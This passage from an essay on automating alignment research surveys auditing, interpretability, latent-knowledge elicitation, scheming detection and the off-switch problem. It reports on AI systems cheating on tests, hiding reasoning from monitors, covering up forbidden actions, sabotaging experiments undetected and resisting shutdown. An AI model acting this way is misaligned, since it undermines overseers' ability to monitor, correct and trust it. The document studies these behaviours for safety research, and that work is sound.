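Carlsmith makes the most direct case against the sceptical conclusion. He thinks automated experiments could do a great deal to automate conceptual research, because many of the obstacles can be studied experimentally. For example, researchers could put deliberate mistakes into philosophical arguments and test which kinds of AI assistance help people find them. They could also ask AIs to forecast the future of a simulated society, then run the simulation to check the forecasts.

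Agents could also study how a skill carries over to harder problems. If people can check physics problems at two levels of difficulty but not at a third, harder level, agents can train an AI on the easiest level and test it on the next. Good results would be some evidence that the AI can handle the level people can't check. Agents could run thousands of such experiments, and none would need a philosophical breakthrough.

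These methods have limits. Carlsmith doubts that a crowd of untrained people could judge a new result in string theory, however much AI help they had. Experts may be in a similar position with some future research. An AI might also learn to produce work that only looks good to people, and a scheming AI could deliberately behave well on the problems people can check.

The delay from the conceptual part depends on its size and on whether automation speeds it up at all. Suppose alignment would take people ten years, and agents do the measurable part ten times as fast.

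| Measurable part | Conceptual part | Total if the conceptual part stays at human speed | Total if it goes twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 years | 2 years | 2.8 years | 1.8 years |
| 5 years | 5 years | 5.5 years | 3 years |
| 2 years | 8 years | 8.2 years | 4.2 years |

If most of the work is conceptual, a tenfold increase in measurable research saves less than two years, while doubling the speed of conceptual research saves another four years. Even slight help with conceptual work could therefore be the most valuable thing automated experiments provide.

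The totals also have to be shorter than the time until more capable AI arrives. If agents also made capabilities research ten times as fast, ten years of capabilities progress would take one year, and alignment would be late in every row of the table. This is why Carlsmith considers it extremely important to be able to slow the development of more capable AI, even if people manage to automate alignment research.

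## Which alignment problems suit hill climbing

Alignment problems differ greatly in how well they suit a loop that keeps whatever raises a score. These six cover most of the range:

- Reducing a known bad behaviour means retraining a model to stop doing something that people have already seen, such as lying under pressure.
- Finding a planted objective means discovering a hidden goal or habit that researchers deliberately trained into a test model.
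- Interpretability means explaining what a model does from its internal activity.
- Eliciting latent knowledge means getting a model to report what it knows, even when people can't check the answer.
- Judging scheming means deciding whether a new, more capable model is strategically pursuing a hidden goal.
- The theory of agents and goals tries to define mathematically what it means for a system to have a goal, and which goals would make it safe.

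The table again marks measured entries M and judgements J.

| Problem | A trial and its cost | Score | Trust in the score | Splits into parts? | How progress came |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known bad behaviour | Retraining a small model, half an hour on one chip (M) | Gap closed on benchmarks | Fairly high for the behaviour tested (M) | Mostly (M) | Small steps and some new ideas (M) |
| Planted objective | One audit by an AI agent, cheap once a test model exists (J) | How often auditors find the flaw | High for planted flaws, unknown for natural ones (J) | Yes, by test model (J) | New tools, then refinements (J) |
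| Interpretability | Cheap to test one component, costly to train a new tool (J) | Effect of changing a component, or help given to auditors | Moderate for one behaviour, low for a whole model (J) | Disputed (J) | Both (M) |
| Latent knowledge | A proposal and a search for counterexamples, hours or days of thought (J) | Accuracy on questions people can check | Low on the questions that matter (J) | Poorly (J) | Mostly new ideas (J) |
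| Scheming | An audit of a new model, days or weeks (J) | No direct score, only success on test models | Low (J) | Partly, but the parts share errors (J) | New kinds of experiment (J) |
| Agents and goals | A definition or theorem, days to years (J) | A proof check, but none for the definition | Exact for the proof only (J) | Proofs do, definitions rarely (J) | New ideas (J) |

### Reducing a known bad behaviour

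This problem suits hill climbing best, as Chen and colleagues' ten teams of agents showed. But progress doesn't have to come in small steps. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes a method from October 2025 called inoculation prompting. The researchers trained a model on examples of cheating at programming tests but added prompts that asked for the cheating, and the model did not learn to cheat.

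Most people would have started by removing the examples, so this method was far from the obvious first step. But an agent that happened to try it would have seen the benefit immediately, because a benchmark for cheating measures what the method changes.

A benchmark for training away a model's faults can capture most of what makes the problem important, provided that people can recognise the faulty behaviour. If alignment required only removing faults that are easy to detect, evhub would expect people to succeed and would compare the task to building a steam engine. The comparison comes from a chart by Chris Olah, which lists the Apollo programme and the P versus NP problem as harder possibilities. The benchmark doesn't measure why the model behaves well, which matters if the model can recognise tests.

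### Finding a planted objective

Researchers know which flaw they planted, so they can score an auditor's answer reliably. The shortage of test models that Marks described in 2025 has also eased. In March 2026, Anthropic released AuditBench, a set of 56 language models with hidden behaviours.

That is enough for agents to develop tools on, for example, 40 models while researchers keep 16 hidden for a final test. The result would still be rough. If a tool finds the flaw in about half of such models, its success rate on 16 of them has a standard error of about 12 percentage points. Repeating the audits on the same 16 models would not remove this uncertainty, because it comes from the choice of test models.

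Planting flaws in a model so that detection can be scored also changes the problem, because it leaves a version of the model from just before the flaw was added. MATS, a programme that trains alignment researchers, lists a method called Diff Mining, which looks for words that distinguish a fine-tuned model from the original. It found more than a third of the biases planted in a set of test models without being told where to look. A goal that developed gradually over months of ordinary training might leave no earlier version to compare. An agent that hill climbs on AuditBench could therefore become very good at spotting recent changes but remain poor at finding old ones.

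Other methods depend less on this comparison. Anthropic's introspection adapters train a model to report behaviours it learned in fine-tuning, and they also worked on models fine-tuned in very different ways. The method is closer to a new idea than to a refinement of earlier audits, but agents can tune it against the same score now that it exists.

### Interpretability

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) divides the reverse engineering of a neural network into three steps: splitting the network into components, describing what each one does, and testing the descriptions. The tests are often easy to score.

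Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, give a good example. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku a set of 129 two-choice questions, and it got them all right. When they added a statement suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%. They traced the drop to one internal feature associated with refusal, which drew the model's attention away from the correct answer. Suppressing that feature raised accuracy to 93%, recovering about 87% of the loss.

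An agent could run thousands of trials, suppressing one feature at a time and recording the effect as a score. The score is better evidence than a correlation because it shows that the feature influences the behaviour. But it doesn't show that the explanation is complete, and it doesn't measure effects on other behaviours. A change could also restore the right answers through a different mechanism from the one that produced the wrong ones.

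Interpretability tools can also improve in small steps, and agents already do this kind of work well. The Jacobian lens shows which concepts a model is using partway through its calculations by averaging, over many positions in a text, how small changes in the model's internal activity affect later activity. Some positions add mostly noise, so Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, grouped similar activity into clusters, made a separate estimate for each, and learned to discard the clusters that gave poor readings. They also borrowed an improvement from another version of the lens and filtered out spurious words. The resulting lens was more reliable across their tests.

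Understanding a whole model this way depends on the model dividing into parts that people can study separately. Many researchers thought that individual neurons were not such parts. According to the theory of superposition, a network with too few neurons for its concepts represents unrelated concepts with the same neurons, so researchers have to separate the concepts first. A common tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to reconstruct the model's activity as accurately as possible using only a few features from a long list.

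A sparse autoencoder's accuracy at reconstructing a model's activations turned out to be a poor guide to its usefulness. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists a report in which Google DeepMind's interpretability team deprioritized sparse autoencoders after negative results on practical tasks. An agent told to improve the reconstruction score would have had no reason to stop, because that score doesn't measure performance on those tasks.

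Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers misread the evidence for superposition. The best-known example was a neuron in an early image-recognition model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata's new explanation is that the neuron responds to a V shape they share, according to a summary of an MIT Technology Review article in *Media Monitor* (2026). Almost none of the neurons in that model's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with no change in the model's size or training data.

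If this also holds for large language models, a network's own neurons are the parts, and agents could study them one by one. Describing the network by its neurons would make a tangled problem separable, just as asking whether the chain and cogs match does for the bicycle. Cammarata proposes running experiments "at agentic scale" to test explanations.

Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, but Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Hilton and Cammarata could both be right, because knowing what makes each neuron respond is much easier than knowing how billions of them together produce a decision.

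### Anthropic's move away from complete explanation

Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly to explain fully how neural networks work. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, had written that it might be possible to understand models' inner workings before the models became overwhelmingly powerful. Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) announced that the team had shifted towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team now concentrates on catching misaligned thinking that a model doesn't write down and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, while continuing some basic research on how models think and generalise.

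Researchers had found it difficult to give a complete account of models' internal activity, but they were making more progress at translating it into text. The need for such translations was also becoming more urgent. Companies monitor models partly by reading their written reasoning, and Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. After models attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, investigators wanted to know what the models had been "thinking". Anthropic already uses the new translation tools in its monitors, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

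Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) describes a move from ambitious reverse engineering to problems that matter directly for safety, with progress measured on proxy tasks. The podcaster Rob Wiblin, introducing an interview with Neel Nanda, says Nanda thinks the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead.

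Both teams replaced a goal that nobody knew how to score with goals they can score at least roughly. Researchers find out within days whether a monitor catches a known case of bad behaviour, which is a good reason to choose such goals. The usual risk remains, and *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review that broadly supports Google DeepMind's change, warns of Goodhart's law. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* goes further and argues that a field can't keep one scoreboard for understanding and another for results, because "the metric one eats the other".

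A time limit of 18 months can also rule out work that would lead to a breakthrough later. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued much as Ngo did, asking readers to imagine Newton or Darwin considering only plans that would work within ten years. This doesn't show that complete explanation would be such a breakthrough, and plenty of research with no foreseeable use never turns out to be useful.

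A more specific loss is the ability to show that a model has no hidden goal. Something close to a full account of the network could show this, whereas a monitor can only fail to find such a goal. This ability was the most valuable thing that complete explanation offered for deciding whether to trust a very capable model, and better monitors don't replace it.

The change still looks sound for the next year or two. Models are already causing harm that investigators struggle to explain, and a full account would probably not arrive in time to help. The change is also a retreat from the harder goal, though a limited one while others pursue that goal. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* estimates that 30 to 60 full-time researchers work on pragmatic interpretability, and its page on *Reverse engineering* estimates 100 to 200 for the older approach. Those figures predate Lindsey's announcement.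 In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director describes the search for mechanistic explanations as an ambitious bet on the core difficulties of alignment.

Automation may later weaken the case for the change. Agents can take over work soonest when it has a score and produces results within 18 months. If they do, people should have more time for the harder goal.

### Eliciting what a model knows but does not say

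*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu for ARC, sets out this problem. In its main example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault, and people watch through a camera. A thief could put a picture of the diamond in front of the lens. The AI might know the diamond was gone, while the people saw nothing wrong.

The aim is to train a reporter, a part of the AI that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People can train it only on cases in which they know the answer. Two very different reporters would do equally well on those cases:

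| Situation | Reporter that states what the AI knows | Reporter that predicts what people would think |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond is there, and people can confirm it | Yes | Yes |
| The diamond is visibly gone | No | No |
| The diamond is gone, but the camera shows a picture of it | No | Yes |

The two reporters give different answers only in the last case, and nobody can label that case correctly, because people who could recognise the trick would not need the reporter. Both reporters therefore get perfect scores in training, and hill climbing on those scores would not favour the honest one, however many trials were run.

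In the 2021 report, a builder proposes a training method, and a breaker tries to describe a plausible situation in which it would produce the dishonest reporter. One such counterexample is enough to reject the method, even if it works in every simple case.

For example, the builder might reward simpler reporters, on the theory that reading off what the AI knows is simpler than imitating a person's beliefs. The breaker then supposes an AI whose concepts are so unlike ours that translating them into an answer about a diamond could be more complicated than predicting what a person would think. The builder might instead give people AI assistants so that they can label harder cases. The breaker then supposes a trick too subtle for people with assistants to detect, and a reporter that predicts what those people would think. Each proposal extends what people can check, and the breaker answers with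 a case slightly harder than they can now check.

ARC offered prizes for solutions in early 2022 and received 197 proposals, none of which solved the problem in the worst case. This standard is strict, since real models may never resemble the breaker's examples, and a method that usually works could still be very useful. But the worst-case standard exposes a weakness that a benchmark of checkable questions would miss. Even the consistency check in the best-documented method from the April experiment wouldn't help, because a reporter that always predicts people's beliefs can be perfectly consistent.

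Newer work reads a model's internal activity more directly. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a model together. One turns a piece of internal activity into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activity from that description alone. The score measures how closely the rebuilt activity matches the original, so nobody has to label anything.

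The descriptions became more informative during training. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, they revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't mention it. AI agents with the tool also did better at investigating a deliberately misaligned model. This is progress on uncovering information that a model has but doesn't disclose, and the researchers confirmed their case studies with other methods.

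A breaker could still object that the score rewards descriptions for helping the second copy rebuild the activity, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in it explicitly rewards being faithful. If a description contains one accurate sentence and one false one, and the second copy learns to ignore the false one, the rebuilt activity is just as close to the original, but a person reading the description is misled. The two copies could even come to use harmless-looking phrases as a code. An agent that improved the rebuilding score might make either problem better or worse, and no one could tell which from the score.

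Researchers are trying to make their tests harder by including difficulties that methods would probably meet in practice. In March 2026, Anthropic published a study of elicitation methods on datasets built this way. Agents could hill climb on such datasets, and could also search for cases where the methods fail. A scored version of the problem remains important only as long as someone keeps adding cases that current methods get wrong.

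### Judging whether a more capable model is scheming

Researchers can train a model to sabotage its work and then check whether an audit catches it. In January 2026, Anthropic reported that its audits could catch a model trained to sabotage overtly. SLEIGHT-Bench, from May, contains records of evasive behaviour designed to exploit the blind spots of AI monitors. Agents could improve their results on both kinds of test.

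The value of an improvement depends on how closely the planted schemers resemble real ones. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model is scheming, and the audit never accuses an innocent model. If the audit catches 90% of schemers, a clean result lowers the chance to about 1%. If agents improve the audit so that it catches 99%, a clean result lowers the chance to about 0.1%, which is a tenfold improvement. But if the audit catches 99% of planted schemers and only 20% of real ones, a clean result lowers the chance only to about 8%.

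The evidence may also get harder to read. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops. evhub sees interpretability as a possible solution. A more capable model can act better in a test, but it is unclear whether it can do so without thinking about the test. Researchers could practise on test models built so that their misalignment shows up only in their internal activity.

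evhub wants researchers to test training methods on models built to go wrong before using them on a new model, so that the real run works the first time. A failed trial on the new model might mean deploying a schemer. The main concern is long training on tasks such as running a business, which can reward a model for acquiring resources and power. In early 2024 evhub gave this a 20% to 25% chance of becoming a catastrophic problem, and now thinks test models can start to reproduce it. Hill climbing would suit these tests, but researchers would still have to judge whether the tests resemble the real run.

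When agents do the research, they may also sabotage it. In March 2025 Anthropic found that models could do this to machine learning experiments without simple AI monitors detecting it. A scheming agent would have more reason to sabotage research on detecting schemers than to sabotage almost any other project.

### The theory of agents and goals

Researchers in this field usually test an idea by writing a definition and trying to prove what follows from it. In the best-known example, an agent with an off switch expects 10 points for finishing its task and 4 for being switched off, so it has a reason to stop people from pressing the switch. If being switched off were worth 12 points, the agent would have a reason to press the switch itself.

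One proposed repair adjusts the points so that both outcomes are always worth the same, which leaves the agent no reason to interfere either way. Nate Soares and colleagues showed in *Corrigibility* (2015) that the agent then also has no reason to keep the switch working, or to build one into any new agent it creates. As with latent knowledge, the repair handles the obvious cases but fails on one that someone had to think of.

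Given AI's recent success in mathematics, agents could be very useful for proving alignment conjectures once someone has stated them. They could also search for counterexamples to a definition in small simulated worlds, which would give them a rough score. But checking a proof can't show whether its definition of "goal" or "agent" describes real AI systems.

Progress on definitions has mostly come from new ideas. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Scott Garrabrant and colleagues asked how a reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it hasn't yet proved or disproved. Earlier work had listed desirable properties for such probabilities. Garrabrant and colleagues replaced the list with a single test. If the probabilities are treated as prices, no efficiently computable trading strategy should be able to make unlimited profits from them while risking only a limited loss. Many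 of the desired properties follow from this test. The result might have scored well on a count of properties satisfied, but trying to raise that count wouldn't have led researchers to think about traders.
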